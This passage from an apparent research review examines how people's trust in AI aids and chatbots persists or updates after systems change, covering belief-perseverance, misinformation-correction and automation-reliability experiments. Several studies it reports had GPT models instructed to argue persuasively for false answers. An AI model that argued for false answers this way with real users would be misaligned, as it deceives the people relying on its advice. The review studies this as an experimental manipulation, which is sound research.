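- When it said that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, he lost 0.74 points. The 0.15 that remained after the retraction was not significant.
- When it said that he had cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree, he lost 0.69 points and got them all back.

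Pooling the three experiments gave no significant lasting effect. But the tests were also too imprecise to rule out a small one.

Retracted claims about people may last longer when they fit something the audience already believes. Mickelberg and colleagues cite a study in which a false allegation about a politician continued to lower opinions of the politician only among supporters of the other party. They also found in earlier work that a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression still affected people's judgments after a clear retraction. The statements about John included one that fitted the accusation, such as a trip to the vet with an injured dog, but readers had no earlier beliefs about him, or about a group he belonged to, that would have made the accusation easier to believe.

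Since 2023, researchers have also disagreed about whether corrections work at all on false beliefs about science. In a second meta-analysis that year, Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to correct such beliefs "were, on average, not successful". After they corrected some coding mistakes, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations across 75 studies, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26.

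Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, showed why the figure was so small. The meta-analysis counted the drop in a false belief after a correction as a positive effect and the belief that remained as a negative effect, then averaged the two kinds. If a false claim raises someone's belief by 40 points and a correction lowers it by 20, the two effects are +20 and −20. Their average is zero, although the correction undid half of the increase.

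When Simmons separated the two, corrections lowered false beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 remained. He advised against quoting even these figures because the studies differed so much. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same objection and estimated that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis took it to mean that corrections have little or no effect.

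Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the average. They said that debunking a belief means getting rid of it, not just weakening it, and that only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects. They also thought that publication bias, the tendency of some results to go unpublished, distorted the two kinds of effect in opposite directions, so combining them gave a more balanced picture. By their count, 6 of the 52 papers had misread them, not 18. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the analysis and got the same main results, with some discrepancies in the robustness checks.

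The dispute is mostly about what to average and what to call the result. Both sides find that corrections weaken false beliefs but don't remove them entirely. Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of the critics, both signed a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association in the same month. In that statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) concluded that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them, and works best when it gives a detailed reason why the claim is wrong.

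### From false evidence to old evidence

In all of these experiments the evidence was false from the start, but a bad session with ChatGPT's old voice mode was valid evidence until OpenAI replaced the model.

This changes how to judge the belief that remains. A student who still holds her belief about the firefighters after the debriefing is making a mistake, because she should be back where she started. But how far a chatbot user should revise her belief depends on how much she has reason to think the update changed.

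The experiments apply directly when evidence about AI is false, such as a forged screenshot, a failure staged as a joke, or a test result caused by a scoring error. People who learn the truth should give such evidence no weight, but the research suggests that some will still give it a little. Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff's result suggests that this could happen even to someone who knew from the start that the screenshot was forged.

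Of the mechanisms that sustain beliefs in these experiments, people's explanations of the evidence are the most likely to matter when the evidence is merely old. Suppose two people ask a chatbot for sources in 2024 and it invents some. One concludes that this version can't search the web. The other concludes that a chatbot only predicts words, so it can't know what is true. Two years later, a new version searches the web and links to real articles. The first person's explanation is out of date, and she could learn this from a single update notice. The second person's explanation isn't tied to any version, and the new model still produces text by predicting it piece by piece, so nothing about the update seems to contradict her.

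The explanation "it only predicts words" is therefore like the general principles that some students wrote about firefighters, while "this version can't search" is closer to restating the two cases. If the same mechanism is at work, how long a bad impression lasts will depend less on how bad the session was than on how the user explained it. The same should be true of good impressions. If someone believes that a chatbot is reliable because it has read the whole internet, that explanation will still seem true to them when a later version performs worse.

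The support for this is modest, since the link between general principles and perseverance was clear in only one of the two firefighter experiments. A simple, direct test would be to give people a weak chatbot, ask half of them to write down why it failed, then switch everyone to a strong one and tell them about the switch. If explaining the failures matters, the people who did so should keep predicting more failures than those who didn't, and more than newcomers who have used only the strong chatbot.

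It is less clear whether such beliefs would survive regular use. After the debriefing, the students in the firefighter study got no new evidence about firefighters, whereas a chatbot user can test the chatbot again in a minute by asking another question. Two studies that did supply new evidence suggest that what people do can then differ from what they say.

Anderson and Kellam (1992) led people to hold a theory about a relationship, then gave them new data. The data changed their general beliefs about the relationship but not their predictions about specific cases. In *Attenuation of Belief Perseverance in a Covariation Judgement Task*, the relationship itself changed, which makes it the closest of these experiments to a chatbot update. Participants learned that certain signs made an outcome more likely. Then, without the researchers discrediting anything, the signs began to make it less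 likely. Participants recognised the reversal when asked, but they still predicted the outcome when they saw the old signs. They did this most when the new evidence didn't identify another sign as the real predictor.

The equivalent for AI would be a user who agrees that the new model is much better but still doesn't give it the tasks the old one failed at. If this is common, a survey asking people how capable AI is would show fewer outdated beliefs than a record of what they use it for would.

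The comparison with AI has two other limits. First, the 1980 students answered the final questions in the same session as the debriefing, and the longest follow-up described here was about a week, while outdated beliefs about AI can be a year old or more. Second, participants couldn't quit and the experimenter chose all the evidence, so the hot stove effect, in which a bad start stops people from trying again, couldn't occur. Under these conditions, beliefs in opposite directions survived about equally well. If low opinions of AI last longer than high ones, the more likely reason is that people with low opinions stop using it.

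An announcement that a model is smarter resembles the typical debriefing in Greenspan and Loftus's study, because it doesn't identify which of a user's beliefs is now wrong. An announcement that the chatbot now links to the articles it cites, with an explanation of how it finds them, resembles the enhanced debriefing, which worked. But an announcement is easier to doubt than a debriefing, because the company has a product to sell and the experimenter doesn't.

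## Experiments in which an automated aid gets better or worse

An automated aid recommends an answer, which a person may accept or reject. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set how often the aid is right, change that rate partway through, and keep asking people what they think of the aid. These experiments resemble a chatbot update more than the debriefing experiments did, because the early evidence is accurate when people see it, and the system changes afterward.

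Most researchers who have run these experiments made the aid worse. A group at Dalhousie University in Canada has also made it better, in three papers that directly test whether a poor start keeps trust low.

### Three hundred soil samples

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), 98 people played a geologist who tests soil by its colour. Each sample was a picture of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49. The aid named a colour, the picture appeared for 1.2 seconds, and the participant chose blue or orange. Participants got no feedback on whether they or the aid had been right.

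Participants saw six blocks of 50 pictures, each representing a new site. The researchers warned them that the aid's accuracy could vary from site to site but did not say how. Accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for 53 people and fell from 100% to 50% for the other 45. After every ten pictures, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how far they agreed that they could trust the system.

The table shows the aid's reliability in each block, and the average up to that point for someone who counted every answer equally.

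| Block | Improving aid | Average so far | Worsening aid | Average so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 65% | 70% | 85% |
| 5 | 90% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% |

Trust in the worsening aid fell after a delay, as expected. Trust in the improving aid also fell, block after block, and did not rise even in the last block, when the aid was always right. Too much weight on early evidence can't easily explain this. Someone who thought the aid never changed should still have raised their estimate of its accuracy from 50% to 75%, and someone who gave more weight to recent answers should have raised it further.

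It is more likely that people could hardly see the improvement. Without feedback, their only clue was whether the aid agreed with their own judgment. If a participant can judge 65% of the pictures correctly unaided, an aid that guesses will agree with her half the time, and a perfect aid 65% of the time. So as the aid goes from guessing to perfect, the rate of agreement rises by only 15 percentage points, and she still disagrees with the perfect aid on about one picture in three. If she trusts her own judgment, she will take those disagreements as the aid's mistakes.

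The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, which ran the study, offers another explanation on its website. People who encounter a faulty aid learn that its advice isn't worth considering, then become less and less likely to check whether it has improved. This would be a form of the hot stove effect within a single session. But it can't be the full explanation, because the participants' accuracy rose along with the aid's, so they must still have used its advice at least some of the time.

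Part of the decline may also have been unrelated to the aid's reliability. Trust fell in both groups, and the experiment had no group with an aid whose reliability stayed constant to show how much trust falls over 300 dull pictures anyway.

In a second experiment, 49 new participants started with an aid that was 70% reliable. It improved to 100% by the fourth block and stayed there. This time trust rose for four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues concluded that developers should wait until an aid is about 70% reliable before releasing it. Earlier research had also suggested this threshold.

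The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers recruited the second group separately instead of randomly assigning people to the two starting points. The 70% group also began with less trust than the 50% group, and its trust fell during the first block. If a bad first block determined trust, the people with the worse aid should have started lower. The two groups' trust moved in different directions afterwards. The 70% group's accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%, even over the final 150 pictures, when they could have scored 100% by accepting every recommendation.

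### Trust stays flat while reliance moves

Accuracy is only a rough guide to whether people are following an aid, so Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, changed the task. Participants answered first, saw the aid's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the aid's answer.

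The researchers recruited 139 people online and excluded 59 whose unaided answers were close to guesswork, leaving 40 with an improving aid and 40 with a worsening one. The reliabilities were the same as before. Stated trust did not change detectably in either group or differ between them. Reliance drifted up as the aid improved and down as it got worse. The two trends differed significantly from each other, although neither was significant alone. Final accuracy closely followed the aid's reliability.

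Reliance changed little. Over the session, it rose by an estimated 10 percentage points or so in one group and fell by about 15 in the other, while the aid's reliability changed by 50. A participant who was right 65% of the time unaided and knew the aid's reliability would never have switched when it was 50% or 60%, and would always have switched when it was 70% or higher.

Final accuracy can follow the aid even if people don't adjust at all. If a participant switches on a fixed share *s* of disagreements, whether or not she was right, her final accuracy is

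(1 − *s*) × her own accuracy + *s* × the aid's reliability.

With an unaided accuracy of 65% and *s* at one half, she scores 57.5% with the worst aid and 82.5% with the best, although she treats them exactly alike. So the accuracy results in all three Dalhousie papers show that people used the aid, but not that they noticed it changing. Only the switching rates are evidence about that, and they suggest that people adjusted modestly.

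Trust and reliance can differ for several reasons. People decide whether to rely on an aid by comparing it with their own guess, so someone who rates her trust in the aid at 40 out of 100 may still follow it on a picture she could barely see. Rittenberg and colleagues cite a tracking experiment in which trust predicted use of the automation only when people were confident in their own ability. The slider also records a general judgment, which a person can leave unchanged while deciding picture by picture whether to follow the aid.

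The same split appears after a temporary failure. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people worked with an AI system that at first made no errors, then made some, then made none again. In the last period, their joint performance with the system and their self-reported reliance on it returned to their earlier levels, but their stated trust did not.

In the covariation experiment described earlier, signs that had predicted an outcome began to predict its absence, and people acknowledged the change but kept acting on the old rule. With the automated aid, people adjusted their behaviour somewhat but didn't change their stated opinion. One difference is that the aid showed them its answer on every picture, so they could follow it without first deciding to go back to it. People have to open a chatbot before it can help, so in that respect the covariation experiment may be the better guide to how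 they use chatbots.

### Feedback after every answer

If people couldn't see the aid improving, telling them the correct answer each time should help. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) gave 80 people this feedback, using the same kind of pictures and the same six reliabilities. They expected trust to rise and fall with the aid's reliability.

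People who started with a perfect aid reported higher trust throughout, and trust did not change detectably in either group over the six blocks. By the end, the first group's aid was right half the time and the second group's was always right, but the first group still trusted its aid more.

Both groups saw an aid that was right 75% of the time overall. By the order-effect test described earlier, the improving group should have finished level or ahead if early evidence counted no more than late evidence. The worsening group finished ahead, so early evidence counted for more. Of the three Dalhousie papers, this one gives the clearest sign of a lasting first impression.

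Holland and Neyedli's statistics need caution because they report 452 degrees of freedom without explaining the figure. Degrees of freedom are, roughly, the number of independent pieces of information behind an estimate of random variation, and comparing two groups with 80 people in total leaves 78. The reported figure would fit an analysis of six block averages from each of 76 people (456 numbers, less four estimated quantities) that treated the averages as if they all came from different people.

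If that is what happened, the difference between the groups would look too certain, because six ratings from one person carry less information than six ratings from six people. The reported test statistic is 28.1. In the worst case, where each person's six ratings were identical, it should be about 4.7, which still passes the usual 5% threshold of about 4.0. The difference between the groups therefore looks fairly safe. The finding that trust stayed flat over time looks less safe, because the test for change would have counted all the differences between people as noise and could have missed a real rise or fall.

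In both groups, people's accuracy changed with the aid's, and it changed more steeply in the group that started with the good aid. In the formula above, the steepness is *s*, the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the aid's answer. So people who started with the good aid probably relied on it more throughout the session, which helped them early on and hurt them later. Holland and Neyedli call this complacency.

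### Early errors and late errors

Other researchers have kept the answers the same and changed only when the errors appear. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a species name that supposedly came from an image classifier. An entomologist had written the labels, and 21 of the 40 were wrong. Half the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. Of the 111 people in the analysis, about half had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and the rest knew little about the subject.

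The order made no detectable difference to the novices, who trusted the classifier throughout and overestimated its accuracy, presumably because they couldn't spot many of the errors. It mattered a great deal to the trained participants. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared, and 21 of the 28 described this in their comments. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, only 8 said that their trust had risen. Eleven said they had never trusted the system, and 5 said their trust had fallen, although the last 19 labels were all correct. One noticed that the classifier got much better towards the end, but said that by then "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

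Nourani and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust after every five photographs and compared the average ratings. Among trained participants, the averages differed sharply between the two orders, but they would have differed even if participants had simply reported the share of correct labels so far. Those reports would average about 80% with the correct labels first and 17% with the wrong ones first, though both would end at 47.5%.

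The better evidence comes from participants' judgments after they had seen everything. Trained participants who saw the correct labels first gave a higher final estimate of the classifier's accuracy than those who saw the errors first, an order effect in the same direction as Holland and Neyedli's. The effect of order on a final trust questionnaire fell just short of significance.

Studies of robots and driving disagree about whether early or late failures damage trust more. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) traces part of the disagreement to how researchers measure trust. One earlier study used a questionnaire after the session and found that late failures reduced trust more, probably because they were fresh in people's minds. In a robot experiment by Desai and colleagues, early failures seemed worse, but the measure was the sum of trust ratings collected during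 the session. That sum includes the whole slow recovery after an early failure, whereas the session ends before trust recovers from a late one.

Ebinger and colleagues put 40 people in a driving simulator with a car that steered itself, and asked them to rate their trust eight times during each drive. On the third drive, the car swerved badly into the next lane twice, near the start or near the end. Trust dropped at once and then recovered fully. It dropped by the same amount whether the swerves came early or late, though the researchers had expected early failures to reduce trust more.

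This result is weak evidence that first impressions don't last, because even the "early" failures came after a practice drive and two drives of about 15 minutes. With about 20 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

A single error can produce the opposite of Nourani and colleagues' result. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people reviewed 14 images alongside a classifier screening them for military threats or for content harmful to children. The classifier made either no false alarms or one, which was mild or serious and came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Participants rated their trust once, after the last image. Both the timing and the severity of the error affected trust, and the researchers warned that a company could make a system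 seem more reliable by arranging its outputs so that a session ends with good results.

That warning depends on the latest answers weighing the most. Asking for one judgment at the end encourages this, but Nourani and colleagues also asked for an accuracy estimate at the end and found that early answers weighed more. The amount of early failure may explain the difference. People can easily forgive one false alarm followed by 13 good answers, but those who recognize 21 wrong labels in a row may make up their minds before the good ones arrive.

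### People who saw the improvement

The improvement in the colour task could barely be seen, but Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, used a task in which anyone could spot a mistake. They showed 153 people 90 photographs with boxes drawn around the human faces. Over three rounds of 30, the share of photographs with correct boxes rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%. Each person saw 18 errors across the three rounds.

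Participants noticed whether their system was getting better or worse. The improving group rated its system's change 1.4 standard deviations higher than the constant group did, and the constant group's rating was about half a standard deviation higher than the worsening group's. But Honeycutt and colleagues detected no difference between the three groups on the trust questionnaire at the end. By the order-effect test, these participants made no error, since systems with the same overall accuracy earned roughly equal trust. Equal trust was cautious, though, because a system that has just gone from 70% to 90% is more likely to be right about the next photograph than one that has gone from 90% to 70%.

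Having to fix the errors did lower trust. Half the participants redrew the boxes, believing that the system would learn from their corrections. They trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who only marked each photograph right or wrong, even when the system improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. If so, people who repair a chatbot's work may underrate it compared with people who just glance at the results.

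The strongest evidence that people's beliefs about an aid do keep up with changes in its reliability comes from a ship-spotting task. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, had participants classify vessels with the help of an aid whose reliability shifted without warning. After each vessel, participants learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid would be right about the next one. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed data from 240 people in three such experiments. In one, the aid's reliability alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels, starting high for some people and low for others.

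On average, the estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but did not fully catch up. The most recent answer had a strong effect on them. The best-fitting rule resembles the earlier example of the user who moves her estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result, except that people seemed to keep two such estimates, one slow and one fast. They used the slow one until the two differed too much, then switched to the fast one. The slow estimate typically moved between 1% and 4% of the way each time. At 3%, it would cover about 70% of the distance to a new level after 40 vessels.

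A model in which people assume the system doesn't change and weigh all their experience equally was the best description of at most 9% of people in any condition. So when people see every outcome and are repeatedly asked about the system, recent results count for more than early ones.

Holland and Neyedli's participants also saw every outcome, but their trust did not keep up with the changes in the aid. The difference may be due to the question they were asked. Hutchinson and colleagues asked how likely the aid was to be right next time, which has a correct answer and concerns the present. Holland and Neyedli asked whether people could trust the system, which may also lead them to consider its past. Honeycutt and colleagues found that the same people could notice a change without revising their trust to match. Survey questions about trust in AI may therefore make people's beliefs look more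 out of date than they are. An easy way to check would be to ask the same people both questions while an aid changes, which no experiment here has done.

### Failures weigh more than successes

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), Yang, Schemanske and Searle tracked trust from one interaction to the next and found that failures lowered it more than successes raised it. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* found a similar contrast over five tasks with a robot. When the robot always worked, trust rose significantly over the five tasks, but the only significant rise from one task to the next was between the first and second. When the robot always failed, trust fell significantly between most consecutive tasks. Trust in the reliable robot started fairly high, which left less room for it to rise.

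Averaging explains a good part of this asymmetry, which psychologists often describe as a bias. If a user thinks a chatbot is right 90% of the time and moves her estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, one success raises it to 91% and one failure lowers it to 81%, a change nine times as large. If the chatbot really is right 90% of the time, it succeeds nine times for every failure, so over a long run her estimate stays near 90%.

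A real bias would change where a user's estimate settles. If she moved her estimate twice as far after failures as this rule requires, it would settle near 82% for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, however long she used it. To show that people overreact to failures, an experimenter has to find this kind of gap between the settled estimate and the true accuracy, not just a bigger drop after an error than rise after a success. This matters for first impressions because a user with this bias would underrate an improved system even if she had forgotten her early experience of it.

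Trust also persists to some extent. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists used an AI system that recognises pills, and each trust rating was close to the one before. The correlation between ratings weakened as they got further apart.

People differed widely around all these averages. Strickland and colleagues could clearly identify the rule that best described 83% of their participants. Among those people, the share best described as not updating at all ranged from 4% to 47% depending on the condition. The share was highest when the aid temporarily dropped from 90% to 70%, a change that a person could reasonably miss or ignore. Some of these participants may not have been trying.

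Chung and Yang, in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), sorted people by how their trust changed and then predicted each person's type from personal characteristics with 70% accuracy. They hope to identify in advance people whose trust departs from Bayesian updating. How good 70% is depends on the share of people in the largest type, because guessing that type for everyone would be right that often.

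Trust also depends on which cases people see. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, trust declined over one series of cases and held steady over another. The clinicians rated wrong recommendations lower even before anyone told them which were wrong, as Nourani and colleagues' entomologists would have.

### What one session with an artificial task can show

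In these experiments, the researchers know exactly how reliable the aid was at every moment, and in most of the experiments they randomly assign participants to see its better and worse periods in different orders. When randomly assigned groups see the same overall performance but end up with different opinions of the aid, the order caused the difference. Surveys of chatbot users can't establish this, because nobody has a complete record of what each user saw.

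These experiments provide much less evidence about how long an impression lasts. At about four seconds a picture, the 300 pictures in the first Dalhousie experiment take little more than 20 minutes. People who still distrusted the aid in the last block had formed that impression only minutes earlier, and a night's sleep might weaken or harden it. The aids also had one level of reliability for one kind of question, so participants had only one thing to be wrong about. A chatbot can improve greatly at programming and barely at all at giving advice, and a user has to work out which of her old opinions the change affects.

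The colour task also has no equivalent of a new version. The Dalhousie participants were told that they had moved to a new site, which gave them a reason to expect the aid to change but no reason to expect it to improve. They also could not turn the aid off. If they could have, some of those who began with the 50% aid would probably have turned it off in the first block, and their reliance and accuracy could not then have risen when the aid improved to 100%.

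## Experiments on feedback, update notices and impressions carried between tasks

In the Dalhousie colour task, telling people the right answer after every picture did not noticeably change their trust in the aid. Feedback had a much larger effect in recent experiments with chatbots, where researchers measured whether people followed the advice.

### Learning whether the advice was right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. In the first two experiments they got 49% right, which is what guessing would give. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor in five short conversations and answered those questions again. The advisor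 was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (GPT-5 in the last experiment), instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true.

The assistant built a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

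| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (online adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could easily be chance. With feedback, people in the same experiment followed the assistant with the good record 46 percentage points more often than the one with the bad record. This is the strongest of the four experiments on feedback, because the researchers randomly decided who received it. (They also gave half the students a one-line hint instead of a conversation, and the table leaves those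 students out.)

In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the 67% who followed the assistant all gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Their choice was still reasonable. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A student who knew this, and who had seen the assistant get four out of four, should have thought it about 80% likely that the assistant was right and she was wrong (using the same uniform prior as in the earlier forty-task example). She learned the assistant's record accurately from the feedback, but she had no sign that the assistant was about to get worse, and its good record made her more likely to accept the first bad answer.

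In the first experiment, the choices of the students who saw the bad record are harder to defend. They felt unsure about the fifth question, with an average confidence that corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right. After watching the assistant fail four times, a careful observer would have been nearly 90% sure of her own answer. Yet 61% of these students switched, although as a group they rated the assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Their ratings moved more than their behaviour did, presumably because a fluent argument can persuade someone who distrusts its source. In the Dalhousie experiments, by contrast, people changed their behaviour a little but not their trust ratings.

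### Whether trust is only ever lost

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in chatbots starts high and is "lost rather than gained". In their fourth experiment, where some advisors were other participants, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human advisor. Participants weren't told whether their advisor was a human or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly afterwards.

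Part of that 83% is due to good arguments rather than trust in AI. The one-line hints in the third experiment separate the two, because they told students only which answer "The LLM Assistant" gave as correct. On early questions, students who disagreed with the hint followed it about 30% of the time. With feedback, reliance on bad hints fell from 29% to 4% over four questions, while reliance on good hints stayed about the same (32% to 28%) despite having plenty of room to rise.

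In conversations, a good record probably made the AI more persuasive. The always-right assistant persuaded 67% of students who had received feedback and 38% of those who had not. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 74% of people in a first conversation where it was equally likely to argue for a true or a false answer, and 90% after four confirmed successes. This comparison was exploratory, and the rise was less certain against a broader baseline. The evidence that confirmed errors lower reliance is solid, but these results weaken the claim that confirmed successes do little to raise it.

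The experiments also show why errors may leave no impression when nobody confirms them. In the second experiment, students who got no feedback resisted many of the assistant's false claims during the first four conversations. When they disagreed with the assistant, they ended up accepting its answer 53% of the time if it was always wrong and 83% of the time if it was always right. But by the fifth question, the students who had resisted followed it as readily as everyone else, because they had rejected particular answers without concluding that the assistant was unreliable.

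Earlier researchers had found that people can judge an adviser without feedback, partly by whether it agrees with them when both are confident, but this works only if people are usually right. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by arranging for participants to be wrong on half of the early questions and for the assistant to disagree with them on half. Outside the laboratory, people are often right, at least in their own field, so experienced users may learn more without feedback than these students did. Participants were also not paid for accuracy, and they had only five conversations with the assistant, all on one day.

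### After seeing an algorithm err

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. This tendency can lead people to reject an algorithm that is better than the alternative, and it seems the obvious way a bad first session could put someone off AI.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) found that showing people the outcome of every prediction increased their reliance on an imperfect AI, which suggests that seeing mistakes is not enough to put people off. In two experiments with 1,511 people, participants predicted whether pairs who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Some participants learned after each revision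 what the couple had decided.

The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved from their first prediction towards the AI's. Outcome feedback increased this by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, even though it exposed the AI's errors. The average error of people's predictions fell much less, by about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and by 0.05, too little to detect, in the other.

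Feedback made people's reactions more extreme in both directions. The share of revisions that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from the prediction rose from 3% to 7%. When people had followed the AI and its prediction was further from the truth than their first guess, they trusted it less for the next couples and often moved in the opposite direction to its advice. Something like algorithm aversion did occur in response to particular errors, but reliance rose on average because the AI's advice was useful. A person who sees only one error and stops using the AI never learns that its advice is useful on average, which is the hot stove effect again.

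In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021) found that people who had become familiar with an algorithm's errors relied on it less than on a human adviser, and that demonstrating the algorithm's ability to learn offset this. But Honeycutt and colleagues' participants noticed that their face detector was improving and still trusted it no more than others trusted one that had stayed the same. Perhaps improvement offsets old errors only if people see it as an ability of the system, but nobody has compared the two demonstrations directly.

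### From one task to the next

A user who tries a new model usually already has an opinion of AI, formed on some other task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much of such an opinion carries over. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran 7,200 trials with 240 participants.

Each participant did three tasks in random order with the same simulated AI, which was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions. Before each question, participants estimated the chance that the AI would get it right. They then chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. Either way, they were shown the AI's answer and the correct one, so they could see how well the AI did even when they didn't use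 it.

People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with a belief 3.0 points higher, or 4.3 points higher in a simpler analysis. Some of this may come from people who choose high numbers on every scale. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task, which depended on the random order, also predicted people's starting belief on the next, and this is stronger evidence of carry-over. Accuracy did not improve the prediction once the analysis included people's belief at the end of the previous task, as one would expect if accuracy affected the next task only through the impression it left.

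Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as an error, because their rational benchmark starts every task afresh. That seems too strict. The same system did all three tasks, and a system that is poor at one thing is somewhat more likely to be poor at another. If participants erred, they misjudged how closely the three abilities were related, which they could not have known before seeing the results.

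Within each task, people's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. To set the benchmark, the researchers asked people in advance what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. The replies showed how much weight each person gave to their starting belief. People then updated an estimated 52% as much as their own replies implied, or 47% to 49% under looser rules for which replies to accept. The estimate is probably a little low, because noise in the replies makes people seem to update less than they do. The strictest analysis could use only 3,430 of the 7,200 updates because many replies were inconsistent.

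These numbers give a rough idea of how long an old impression would last. Suppose one person finishes a task thinking that the AI is right 40% of the time and another finishes thinking 80%. On the 0.3 estimate, they begin the next task 12 points apart instead of 40. If a starting belief counts for as much as ten observed answers, the gap should narrow to 6 points after both see the same ten answers. If they updated half as much, they would still be 9 points apart.

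A 12-point gap in belief has a modest practical effect. Belief strongly predicted whether people let the AI answer, but by the published estimates, a 12-point difference changes the odds by a factor of only about 1.2. The same gap may matter much more when a person decides once whether to subscribe, or whether to try AI again at all.

The same researchers also asked participants to rate how much they generally trust automation on a five-point scale. Each extra point was associated with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. Some of what looks like a lasting first impression of a chatbot may therefore be an attitude the user had before opening it.

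The experiment used the same AI throughout, so applying its result to a new model requires a guess. When a new model keeps the old name and does the same jobs, people have more reason to carry over their opinion than they had between the grammar and travel tasks. A clear announcement of the change gives them a reason to carry over less of it.

Impressions also spread between unrelated systems. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, *One Bad Apple*, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other algorithms. In another experiment, by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, people who had watched one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general, and did so more than people who had watched a human do the same. If this is common, a user who had a bad experience with one company's chatbot needs a reason to trust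 a rival's, and she may never see an update notice from the first company.

### Judging what cannot be checked by what can

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) studied how people treat answers they cannot check. They asked 300 people to judge an AI's labels for pictures, without giving them feedback. Half the pictures showed familiar things, such as a circle or a cat, and half showed things participants did not know, such as a ptarmigan or a shape the researchers invented. Participants were nearly always right about the labels for familiar pictures and at chance on the others.

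The odds that someone would accept a label for an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times higher if the AI had just labelled a familiar one correctly. This is sensible when a system's accuracy on familiar pictures is correlated with its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, as it was in this experiment, but misleading otherwise. Almost anyone can spot an AI's mistakes on simple riddles, like the one about driving to the car wash. If people generalize in the same way, those mistakes will shape their opinions of its code and mathematics, where most people can't check the answers.

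### Accuracy claims, labels and explanations

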